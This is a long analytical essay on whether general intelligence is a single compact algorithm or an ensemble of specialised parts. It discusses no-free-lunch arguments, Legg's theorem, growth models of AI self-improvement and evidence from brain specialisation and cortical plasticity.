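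Suppose an AI takes 20 days to learn a field to an expert's standard, and a better maker cuts this to 10. The AI can then learn 30 more fields in 300 days instead of 600, but its existing specialists are no better than before. DragonGod's distinction is correct up to this point, but the AI could also use the better maker to retrain its old specialists. If it had stopped training them for lack of time or data, faster learning would make them more accurate too. If they had already reached the limit of what the old maker could produce, improving them would require a maker with a higher limit, not just a faster one. Designing AI is also one of the fields the AI can learn, so faster learning could speed up work on the maker itself.

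The reader also pointed out that even a single process wouldn't carry every improvement over to every field. An AI gets better at chess partly by learning about particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help it play Go. A compact algorithm would still have to learn the facts of each field separately.

The most recent defence of specialisation, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that neither people nor machines are truly general. It proposes that researchers aim for AI that can *learn* to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't, with progress measured by how fast an AI acquires new skills. An AI that scored well on this measure would have a very good maker of specialists, so a person can reject "general intelligence" as a concept and still expect one mechanism to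 produce skill in every important field.

### No free lunch

The theoretical case against a compact algorithm usually starts from the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one about learning to sort things into two classes. On average across all possible problems of this kind, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen examples right.

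A small example shows why. A lamp is red or green on each of three days, and a learner sees the first two days and predicts the third. There are eight possible histories: RRR, RRG, RGR, RGG, GRR, GRG, GGR and GGG. A learner that expects the third day to match the second is right in four of them (RRR, RGG, GRR and GGG), and one that expects the opposite is right in the other four. No rule can do better, because whatever the colours on the first two days, one possible history ends in red and one in green.

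Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

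Yudkowsky argued mainly that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible history, and almost all long histories have no pattern. If every history were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. The real world is full of patterns, and some learners can use a much wider range of them than others. One of his examples is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts coin flips. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 50% before any flips, and five in six after four heads and no tails.

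We can compare this rule with two others. A narrower one always gives heads a probability of 73%, whatever has happened before. A broader one works like Laplace's rule but also recognises repeating patterns. If each of them always bets on the side it thinks more likely, its long-run success rate depends on the source of the flips:

| Source of the flips | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule plus repeating patterns |
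|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated forever | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the long run, the broader rules do at least as well in every row. They fail on some sequences, such as one that follows a pattern until the learner relies on it and then breaks the pattern. By the theorem, such sequences cancel out the gains if all sequences are equally common, but a learner loses little if these sequences are rare.

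Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Chollet's animals. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because human intelligence can solve a much broader, though still limited, range of problems. Chollet had doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky granted that the brain's inborn control of movement might be too narrow for that, but he expected people at a console to learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and far surpassed human players. He saw no strong reason why an AI couldn't learn to reason or do science in a similar way. Go favours his argument, though, because the program was given the rules and could always determine who had won.

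Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a general learner can be compact. The most general predictor he discusses is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. DragonGod accepted that the world has structure but suggested that general intelligence will look more like a single compact algorithm the more structure there is to exploit. DragonGod took the specialised parts of the human brain as a sign that the world has too little structure for us to escape the theorem's limits completely.

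The reader who proposed three kinds of system disputed the link between the amount of structure and the simplicity of the best method. Suppose an explorer is searching for the highest point in one of two landscapes. The first is a single broad hill under many random bumps. The bumps limit how well anyone can do, but the best available method is a simple one that finds the hill. The second is a flat plain with a hundred very tall, narrow spikes. It has much more structure to exploit, but the explorer has to find and deal with each spike separately. The objection seems logically right to me, and it means that specialised parts in the brain are weak evidence of how much structure the world has.

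Goldblum and colleagues offer more direct evidence that very different fields have structure in common. The chance that some program shortens a random string by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000, yet real data sets can be compressed a great deal, and so can the correct answers that go with them. The researchers turned tables of data, for instance about airline delays, into images and fed them to neural networks designed for vision. Although the data was not visual, the networks learned the correct answers more easily than random ones. The researchers attribute this to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in language models, even untrained ones.

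So one short learning recipe can work in many unrelated fields. This is good evidence that a general learner can be simple to describe, but it doesn't show how the trained network works inside, or that a network designed for vision is the best choice for predicting airline delays. The researchers' account of a universal learner also includes a single program that contains many learning methods, tries them on part of the data, and keeps whichever predicts the rest best. They found that choosing this way loses little accuracy, even with many methods to choose from.

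### Specialisation under limited resources

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis revived the dispute between Chollet and Yudkowsky in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the concept, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He used "general" to mean that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

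*AI Must Embrace Specialization*, by Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues, responds that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within their actual limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In chess, for example, even Carlsen loses to an ordinary computer. The paper also gives a more practical version of the no-free-lunch argument. A system that spends a fixed amount of energy on a few tasks will usually outperform one that spreads the same energy over many, and if the number of tasks is infinite, each gets almost nothing. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do worse than specialised systems at each task, unless it develops specialised parts internally.

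This is a better argument than the theorem alone, because it applies even in a world full of patterns, but it is weaker the more the tasks have in common. If a hundred tasks all require arithmetic, a system needs to learn arithmetic only once, so covering all hundred takes much less than a hundred times the resources needed for one. The argument also concerns finished systems more than the method that creates them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that as computing power grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them. They insist only that the system should then concentrate on proteins. Their position is compatible with a single short recipe that produces a different specialist for each job.

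### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, imagines a predictor that reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each symbol before seeing it. The predictor learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It can use unlimited time, memory and data.

Legg first showed that every predictor fails completely on some sequence. One can construct such a sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor always predicts 0, the result is 1111…. If it predicts that each symbol will repeat the one before, and starts by predicting 0, the result is 101010…. The program that writes the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

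Suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above n. Since that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, the predictor must have a complexity of about n or more. A powerful predictor of this kind can't be simple, even with unlimited resources. Legg also showed that predictors only slightly more complex than n do exist. Beyond a certain point, perhaps around n = 1,000, nobody can prove mathematically that a given program is one of them, so he concluded that work on very general predictors would have to rely mainly on experiment.

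The theorem limits how simple a learner can be before it sees any data, and only if it must be able to learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including those constructed to defeat it. Legg points out that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a random block of a million bits that repeats forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program of a few lines can learn it by finding the shortest block that fits everything so far and assuming that it will repeat. The program acquires the million bits by reading them, much as a learning recipe turns a huge body of text into a trained model.

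Legg also found that the sequences that demand complex predictors take a huge amount of computation to produce. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program can write the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. For n = 100, this limit is about 10^30 steps, which would take 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. People and AIs will rarely encounter data from a source that slow.

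However, the short predictor, like AIXI, needs an enormous amount of computation. To predict the symbol after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, a total of about 6 × 10^60 steps. Legg notes that his results also hold for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. So for every fast predictor, there is a sequence that defeats it and is nearly as fast to generate. This version is more relevant to compact intelligence, which has to be efficient. But generating the sequence still requires a copy of the predictor, and there is no reason to expect one in nature, though an opponent in a game or a financial market might have one.

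These results leave open whether any compact algorithm works well on the problems that actually occur.

### Generality as a threshold

Some AI safety researchers think a mind either has generality or lacks it. They compare generality to Turing completeness, a computer's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A calculator that can only add and multiply doesn't have this ability, and adding a few more functions won't provide it. In their view, a general mind must be able to form concepts about any subject and make plans with any concept it forms. A large stock of ready-made skills can't replace these abilities, because it fails whenever a problem requires a really new skill. They therefore expect an AI's capability to jump once the last piece of the general mechanism is in place.

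This view requires the ability to make new specialised parts to arrive as a whole, but it doesn't require intelligence to be compact. A mind crosses the threshold when it can make new specialised parts instead of relying on a fixed set, and it could still do most of its work with thousands of narrow skills.

The comparison with Turing completeness partly weakens the argument it is meant to support. Turing completeness is very easy to achieve. Some systems that are only a row of cells switching on and off by a fixed rule have it, and ordinary computers have had it for decades. Simplified versions of AIXI combine a very general way of representing the world with a general method of planning, but they mastered only simple games. A system's abilities given unlimited time are a poor guide to what it can do in a week. Hutter, whose theory of intelligence is about as general as such a theory can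 be, treats intelligence as a matter of degree and considers any cut-off arbitrary.

Capability could also rise very steeply without any threshold of this kind. Suppose each idea a mind has leads on average to r more ideas, each of which leads to r more. One idea then produces 1/(1 − r) ideas in total, including itself. The total is 2 when r = 0.5, 10 when r = 0.9 and 100 when r = 0.99, and it has no limit once r reaches 1. Even though the mind improves smoothly, someone who counted only its ideas would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden leap.

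It is hard to test which of these pictures is right. People who believe in a threshold accept that an AI might be weak just after crossing it, because the general mechanism might at first have little computing power and rarely be in control. They also accept that an AI with an enormous stock of skills could pass most tests of originality by recombining those skills. We would therefore expect steady progress on such tests for a while whether or not there is a threshold.

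## Whether a fast explosion needs a simple structure

DragonGod thought that the structure of intelligence largely settles how fast AI can take off. According to *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, whether a fast takeoff is possible at all depends chiefly on which of the two models is true. As a list of premises, the argument against foom is:

1. An ensemble has to improve part by part.
2. Gains in one part do not carry over to the others.
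3. Each part gives smaller and smaller returns as it gets better.
4. The whole therefore improves too slowly for foom.

DragonGod's main example is prediction. With a compact algorithm, an AI that had learned to predict events in one field could extrapolate to others. An ensemble would have to learn every field separately, for less reward each time. DragonGod concluded that takeoff would be extremely slow if intelligence is an ensemble, and that strongly superhuman AI might never appear, because investors would get better returns elsewhere, such as in energy.

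The first three premises concern how much work there is. How long the work takes also depends on the number of workers, which grows during an intelligence explosion. So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, and each premise is also weaker than it looks.

### Improving part by part

Copies of an AI could learn different fields at the same time, although the phrase "part by part" suggests learning them one after another. Suppose there are 1,000 fields and each takes 20 days to learn. One AI that learns them in turn needs about 55 years. A thousand copies that learn one field each need 20 days and the same total amount of computation. A reader of DragonGod's post asked why an AI that can run in parallel couldn't learn every field, and the post has no good answer.

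Machines also have to learn each field only once, whereas every new surgeon has to go through medical school. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that training a very intelligent machine costs a lot but training the next one costs very little, because the first can pass on the contents of its memory.

An explosion doesn't require progress in every field. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) is sceptical of an explosion but observes that the only abilities that matter for one are those that help to increase intelligence. An AI that can't cook or read faces could still write training code, choose experiments and interpret the results. If intelligence is an ensemble of 1,000 parts and AI research uses 50 of them, those 50 determine whether progress is self-reinforcing, and the other 950 can catch up later.

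Finally, an ensemble can retrain all its specialists once it has a better way of making them. So an ensemble takes more separate work than a compact algorithm, but much of it can be done in parallel.

### Gains that carry over

A gain in one part can reach another part in two ways. The skill itself may carry over, as when practice at algebra helps with physics, or the first part may do something useful for the second. Getting better at writing code for chips doesn't make an AI better at choosing experiments, but its experiments finish sooner, so it can run more of them. DragonGod's premise denies that skills carry over, but an explosion can rely entirely on parts doing useful work for each other.

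*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how strong this second kind can be. It models a small gain in an AI's research ability over successive development cycles. Burtsev calculates a "reproduction number", which compares how much new gain the original gain produces per cycle with how much harder further progress has become. The gain grows from cycle to cycle if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

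Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6. Neither can sustain a self-amplifying process on its own, since a gain of 10 points leads to 6 more, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. But if they also share their results, and a gain in one produces 0.6 times as much in the other, their combined reproduction number is 1.2. If both start with a gain of 10, each then gains 12, with 6 from its own work and 6 from the other's, and 14.4 in the round after that.

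Burtsev's model concerns organisations, but the arithmetic is the same for the parts of one AI. No single part has to be able to improve itself, but the parts do have to improve one another in a loop. If the chip code speeds up the experiments but the experiments never lead to better chip code, the reproduction number stays at 0.6.

### Falling returns

DragonGod supports the claim of falling returns with a calculation about betting. When a person profits from accurate predictions roughly as a bettor or an insurer does, the benefit of each further improvement shrinks exponentially. For example, if each unit of effort adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2.

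DragonGod acknowledged that this doesn't hold everywhere, since a small edge can be worth a lot when the winner takes most of the prize. A reader added that the benefit of better predictions may rise steeply until one matches one's rivals, and only then flatten.

Returns that shrink this fast would prevent an explosion whatever the structure of intelligence. A single algorithm with these returns also stops at 2, while a hundred parts with the same returns can reach a combined total of 200, so having many parts, if anything, leaves more room to grow.

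Returns can also diminish more gradually, so that progress gets harder without reaching a ceiling. The economic models of research, including the one below, assume diminishing returns of this kind.

### A model with many parts

A small model can separate the effect of having many parts from the effect of having difficult ones. It is an illustration, and its numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy. Each part of the AI improves according to

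dc/dt = δ·(s·L)^λ·c^(1−β)

Here c is the capability of the part, L is total AI labour, s is the share of that labour spent on the part, and δ is a constant. As before, λ captures duplicated effort and β captures ideas getting harder to find. AI labour is proportional to the AI's overall capability, A.

With a single part, c equals A, and the model reduces to the earlier one, dA/dt = k·A^p with p = 1 + λ − β. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, then p = 1.2 and growth is explosive. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1 per year, capability becomes infinite after 5 years.

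Now suppose there are a hundred equal parts, each as hard to improve as the single one was. Each part gets a hundredth of the labour and, because λ = 0.5, progresses a tenth as fast. Everything therefore takes ten times as long, and capability becomes infinite after 50 years. The slowdown is less than a hundredfold because workers spread over a hundred problems duplicate less of each other's work.

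The number of parts changes the speed of growth but not the exponent. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a fast explosion, since a tenfold rise takes 18 years instead of less than two. Unlike a low exponent, though, this obstacle can be overcome with more resources. A hundred times as much computing power, for example, would bring the 50 years back down to 5. Burtsev's model gives a similar result, in that a higher basic rate of research makes progress faster without changing whether it amplifies itself.

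Forecasters can also easily count the parts twice. They usually estimate k from the past progress of AI. The researchers who made that progress had to divide their efforts among all the parts that needed work, so the estimate already includes the resulting slowdown. If k is 0.1 per year, capability becomes infinite after 50 years whether there is one very difficult part or a hundred easier ones. The number of parts would justify a further correction only if AI will soon need many parts that nobody has started on.

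That exception could change the exponent too. Economists disagree about why the world's growing number of researchers has not made its economy grow ever faster. Jones argues that ideas get harder to find. The main alternative, which Philip Trammell discusses in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, is that researchers work on more and more products as their number grows, which keeps the effort per product, and therefore the growth rate, the same.

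We can add this to the illustration by letting the number of parts rise as A^m, with new parts starting at the same level as the old ones. The exponent then falls to p = 1 + λ·(1 − m) − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, growth is explosive only if m is below 0.4, so the number of parts must grow less than about sixfold for every hundredfold rise in capability. A sceptic about foom would therefore do better to argue that the number of parts keeps growing than to argue that it is large.

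Trammell doubts that the theory holds for the economy as a whole. He thinks progress per researcher has declined mostly because ideas have become harder to find. He also found that almost all models of the alternative kind have the absurd implication that a society could produce unlimited output almost at once by rapidly narrowing its range of products. In these models, products multiply because each inventor needs a monopoly on something to recover their costs. An AI project that controls its own research doesn't have this reason to start new lines of work, although it might have others.

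### Bottlenecks and substitutes

So far all the parts have been equally hard. Suppose instead that the AI is only as capable as its weakest part, and that β is 0.7 instead of 0.3 for one part. In the long run almost all the labour goes to this part. The exponent falls to p = 1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, and capability never becomes infinite.

This is the best case for the view that a composite structure prevents an explosion. However, the bottleneck can take a long time to have much effect. The table compares a case with a hundred equally hard parts to a case with 99 of those parts and one harder part. All the parts start at the same level, and the AI always divides its labour to keep them equal.

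| Rise in capability | All 100 parts with β = 0.3 | One of the 100 with β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 18.5 years | 18.6 years |
| 100 times | 30 years | 31 years |
| 1,000 times | 37 years | 42 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 47 years | 102 years |
| Without limit | 50 years | Never |

At first the hard part takes only a hundredth of the labour, and it doesn't take half of it until capability has risen about 300-fold. So one hard part among many might make no visible difference until AI was already far more capable than people.

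A necessary part is a much bigger obstacle to a fast explosion if more AI labour doesn't speed it up at all. If a system can't improve without the results of a year-long experiment, neither a million copies nor a brilliant design for the rest of the system will produce those results in a month. In the model, λ is 0 for such a part, and the whole system can't improve faster than that part does.

The opposite happens if parts can replace each other. Suppose β is 0.7 for 99 parts and 0.3 for the last, and any part can do the work of all the others. The AI can ignore the 99 hard parts and put all its labour into the easy one, so p is 1.2 again and capability becomes infinite after 5 years.

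Real research probably lies between these extremes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, where more work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. AI can do some of the tasks, and human researchers do the rest. As AI advances, it can do a larger share of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and gets more work out of each unit of computing power, which he calls efficiency.

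Even with unlimited computing power, the tasks that only people can do limit how fast research can go, and that limit depends heavily on how well other tasks can make up for them. If tasks can't make up for each other at all and AI does 90% of them, all the human researchers can move to the other 10%, and research goes ten times faster. Thorstad's example of an algorithm with one slow step has the same limit. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses in most calculations, the limit is about 370 times the human-only level. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times with no substitution and more than 100,000 times with Tadepalli's degree of substitution.

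Tadepalli then proves that whichever of the two kinds of progress is slower decides whether growth explodes:

- If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks almost for free, but people are still a bottleneck for the rest.
- If only capability improves, AI can do nearly everything, but its fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. A composite process can explode even if AI never takes over every task, as long as the share that people still do keeps shrinking quickly enough. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which may be another bottleneck.

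In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a model of the wider economy. In their model, progress in one field of research raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

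Whole routes to better AI can also substitute for each other. Forethought, a research organisation, judges that better software alone has about a 50% chance of being able to keep AI progress accelerating. Its estimates are about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. If any one of these routes is enough, an obstacle in software would stop the acceleration only if the other two were also blocked. But an explosion that had to use the chip routes would be slower.

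### Composite and fast

The simplest way to improve every part of an AI at once is to run it on faster hardware. A processor that is twice as fast will run a vision system, a language system and a planner at double speed, even if the three have nothing else in common.

Solomonoff built his forecast on this effect. The doublings in two years, one year and six months described earlier are a simplified version of it. His original assumption was that the cost of computing halves every four years, at a rate proportional to the size of the scientific community that works on computers. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years, which makes further artificial scientists cheaper, and so on. He wrote this as two equations:

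dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the community, human and artificial, x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending, and A is a constant (not capability, as elsewhere). The solution becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If a year's spending would buy, at the initial price, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, this happens after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down near that date, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

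These equations don't depend on how the artificial scientists think. Solomonoff expected the first human-level machine to require a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the most critical bottleneck. He doubted that a large collection of expert systems, each a program full of facts and rules about one field, would be a good enough substitute. But if such a collection could do a computer scientist's work, the equations would apply to it unchanged. So simplicity may affect how soon an explosion can begin but not how fast it goes.

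A second way to improve many parts at once is to run many copies of an AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as the basic mechanism, in which better AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI. It lists limited data and limited computing power for experiments as the main factors that slow this process. The copies share both, so running a thousand times as many copies doesn't allow a thousand times as many experiments.

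Adding copies of researchers can also speed up progress less than making the same researchers think faster. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times faster. The same researchers thinking a hundred times faster would make progress a hundred times faster, at least on problems that require only thought. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that such limits on working in parallel could delay an explosion.

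Tadepalli also objects to the standard model's assumption that enough researchers of low ability can replace any researcher of high ability. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it does seem doubtful that any number of beginners would have had the same ideas. An AI that can't do some essential task would have the same problem, however many copies of itself it made.

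On second thought, Solomonoff expected that while two scientists working separately do about twice as much as one, doubling the size of one large machine would much more than double its scientific output, because its parts would communicate so quickly and completely. In the model, λ would then be above 1. He gave no measurements, and later economists assume the opposite, but their assumption comes from experience with people, who have to share ideas through speech and writing.

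The most developed picture of a composite system that improves rapidly comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs some kind of task, such as translating languages, designing systems, testing them or preparing training data. One crucial service is developing new services.

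AI research consists of tasks like these, so AI can automate it bit by bit. As AI does more of the work, AI technology improves faster, and the improvement spreads through the whole collection. Drexler argues that this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. An agent that rewrites itself has "no natural role" in this process, because no system has to modify itself for the next system to be better. He thinks people could guide and monitor the process from outside without slowing the basic research.

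Drexler's services closely resemble DragonGod's ensemble, especially one that creates its own specialists. The two writers draw nearly opposite conclusions from this structure because they consider different gains. DragonGod asks how much one specialist's progress improves another's skill, while Drexler asks how much it helps build the next specialist. Drexler's question is the right one for an explosion, but his argument concerns who does the work and doesn't establish that the returns are high enough. A fully automatic research system would still slow down if β were larger than λ.

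### Simple and slow

A simple system can be slow to improve because little remains to improve. The halving search described earlier is a very simple algorithm, and it finds a name among a million in at most 20 comparisons. No AI, however intelligent, could devise a method of comparing names that guarantees success in 19, because 19 halvings can single out one name among at most 524,288.

Benthall argues that something similar is true of prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He starts from Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence I:

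dI/dt = (optimisation power) / (recalcitrance)

Optimisation power is the effort put into raising intelligence, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Benthall calls this an explosion, although p is only 1. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is at most linear.

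To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall imagines an ideal predictor. It begins with a prior, meaning how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and then updates these probabilities by the rules of statistics. It can become a better predictor in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can carry out the calculation more exactly, but never more than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can find faster ways to calculate, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
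- **Prior.** It could start from better assumptions. Benthall argues that it can't choose these intelligently, since a prior is by definition whatever the predictor has not learned from data.
- **Data.** It can collect better evidence. There is no obvious limit to this, but the predictor has to deal with the outside world, where evidence may be costly or slow to arrive.

He concludes that a system can't get far by changing only its own algorithms and would mainly need better hardware and data. If these become harder to acquire as the system grows, an explosion is very unlikely. He doesn't regard the argument as decisive.

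Benthall describes real limits but doesn't show that an AI would be close to them. Exact calculation over a rich set of hypotheses takes an impossible amount of computation, as AIXI illustrates. Every real system therefore uses shortcuts, and nobody knows how much better those could become. His point about priors is true mostly by definition. A neural network's architecture works much like a prior, since it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers train several architectures on the same data, compare the results and use the best one in the next model. Benthall might count this as learning from data, but it still improves the next model.

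A simple structure guarantees neither easy progress nor an explosion, because both depend on how far the algorithm is from its limit. Burtsev adds such a limit to the model of development cycles. The system may amplify its own progress for a while, but the problems get harder without bound as it approaches the limit, so the reproduction number eventually drops below 1. A new scientific idea can move the limit further away, and the process may then start again.

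### Generation time

Every model that becomes infinite after 5 or 50 years assumes that improvements take effect continuously. Ord examines what changes when they arrive in rounds, each one generation time long. He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together without end, have a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together without end, have no limit.

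If the rounds last 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. If they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite period therefore requires their length to approach zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite.

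The size of the gain per round matters surprisingly little for this result, and large gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord compares two cases. In the first, each round multiplies capability by 2^A, which is extremely fast growth, but the length of the nth round shrinks only as 1/n. Capability then stays finite at every date. In the second, the nth round adds just 1/n to capability, but its length shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and capability becomes infinite within a finite time.

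It seems very unlikely to him that generation times can approach zero, since each kind of improvement takes some minimum amount of time. A minimum rules out infinite growth, but it doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. We can see the difference by giving the one-part example (p = 1.2, k = 1) rounds of a fixed length:

| Length of a round | Capability after 5 years |
|---|---|
| No delay | Infinite |
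| 3 months | About 2,400 times the start |
| 1 year | About 76 times the start |

If each round instead adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes steadily exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Ord finds this quite plausible. He describes an explosion in which progress first speeds up as AI replaces slower human work, then continues at a high but constant rate, and finally levels off. He also notes that even if the shape of growth didn't change, AI that made research ten times faster would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

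A minimum generation time affects simple and composite systems in the same way, because it limits the number of rounds regardless of what happens in each one. If Burtsev's reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes three months, a small gain can at most double each cycle, or grow sixteenfold in a year, however many researchers or chips the project has.

Structure can affect how short the rounds become. If all the parts of a composite system must fit together, each round lasts as long as the slowest part takes to improve, while a single quick edit might improve everything in a compact system. But an AI may be able to replace one part of a composite system and leave the others in place, and a compact algorithm may need months of retraining after every change. Present-day AI has a short recipe but takes a long time to train, so a simple recipe doesn't guarantee short rounds.

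Trammell considers a related limit on how fast each part can improve. Perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. He calculates that even if every product has a maximum rate of improvement, a fully automated economy could grow doubly exponentially, because the robots that build more robots would themselves keep improving. The growth rate would keep rising forever, though perhaps not very quickly.

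People have defended all four combinations of structure and difficulty. Among them, Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell base their views on the brain. Byrnes expects a fairly simple core algorithm that leaves much room for improvement, while Cannell thinks the brain's general learning method is already close to the limits of efficiency. The table has no separate rows for Thorstad or for Eth and Davidson because they argue mainly about difficulty. The placements are approximate, especially for Hanson, who expects AI to speed up growth a great deal, but across the whole economy.

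| | Easy to improve | Hard to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yudkowsky: a better architecture improves everything, and the gains feed on themselves. Byrnes: one core algorithm, with much room for improvement. | Benthall: an ideal predictor soon runs out of ways to improve itself. Cannell: one learning method, already near its limits. |
| Composite | Drexler: many AI services automate the research that improves them all. | DragonGod: many narrow solvers, each with falling returns. Hanson: many modest improvements, with no sudden leap by one system. |

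## What brains and their evolution suggest

The human brain is the only general intelligence that people have studied for a long time, and both sides of the dispute cite it. Those who think intelligence has many parts point to brain regions that each do one job, while those who think it is simple point to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has a similar structure throughout and can take on new work. The evolution of an ape's brain into a human one also gives some idea of how hard it is to increase intelligence.

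### Specialised regions and flexible cortex

DragonGod's main example of a specialised part is face recognition. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes how an adult with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart but still tell other objects apart. Much more rarely, a person can no longer recognise objects but still recognises faces. A single shared system could explain the first condition if faces were the hardest case, but it could not explain the second, because damage would affect faces first. Adults must therefore use at least partly separate machinery for faces and for objects.

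Face recognition also narrows during infancy. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In another experiment, researchers showed white infants faces from four racial groups and judged recognition by where the infants looked. They recognised faces from all four groups at three months, only white and Chinese faces at six months, and only white faces at nine. DragonGod concludes that the brain has no fully general method even for faces. But the narrowing depends on which faces a child sees, so it results from learning. A general learner with limited capacity would also come to specialise in the faces it sees most often.

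The cortex has six layers almost everywhere, which is some evidence for a general learner. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes the cortex as roughly 100 million repeats of a similar small unit, and thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. DragonGod acknowledges that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading Braille and understanding speech. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed that this region helps people who have been blind from an early age read Braille. Magnetic pulses over it made them misread Braille letters, while the same pulses did not affect sighted people's sense of touch.

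Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets reacted to light arriving by this route as light, not sound. The cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex, so the regions are not fully interchangeable. But much of a region's specialisation evidently comes from the signals it receives.

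These findings fit together if the brain has a general way of learning that produces specialized regions and circuits. Children recover from damage to the face region better than adults, whose brain regions have already specialized. Practice also seems to create dedicated circuits for chess, typing and the piano, skills that evolution cannot have prepared anyone for. DragonGod describes the brain's general machinery as a procedure for creating narrow problem-solvers, which makes the brain the kind of ensemble that can keep adding members.

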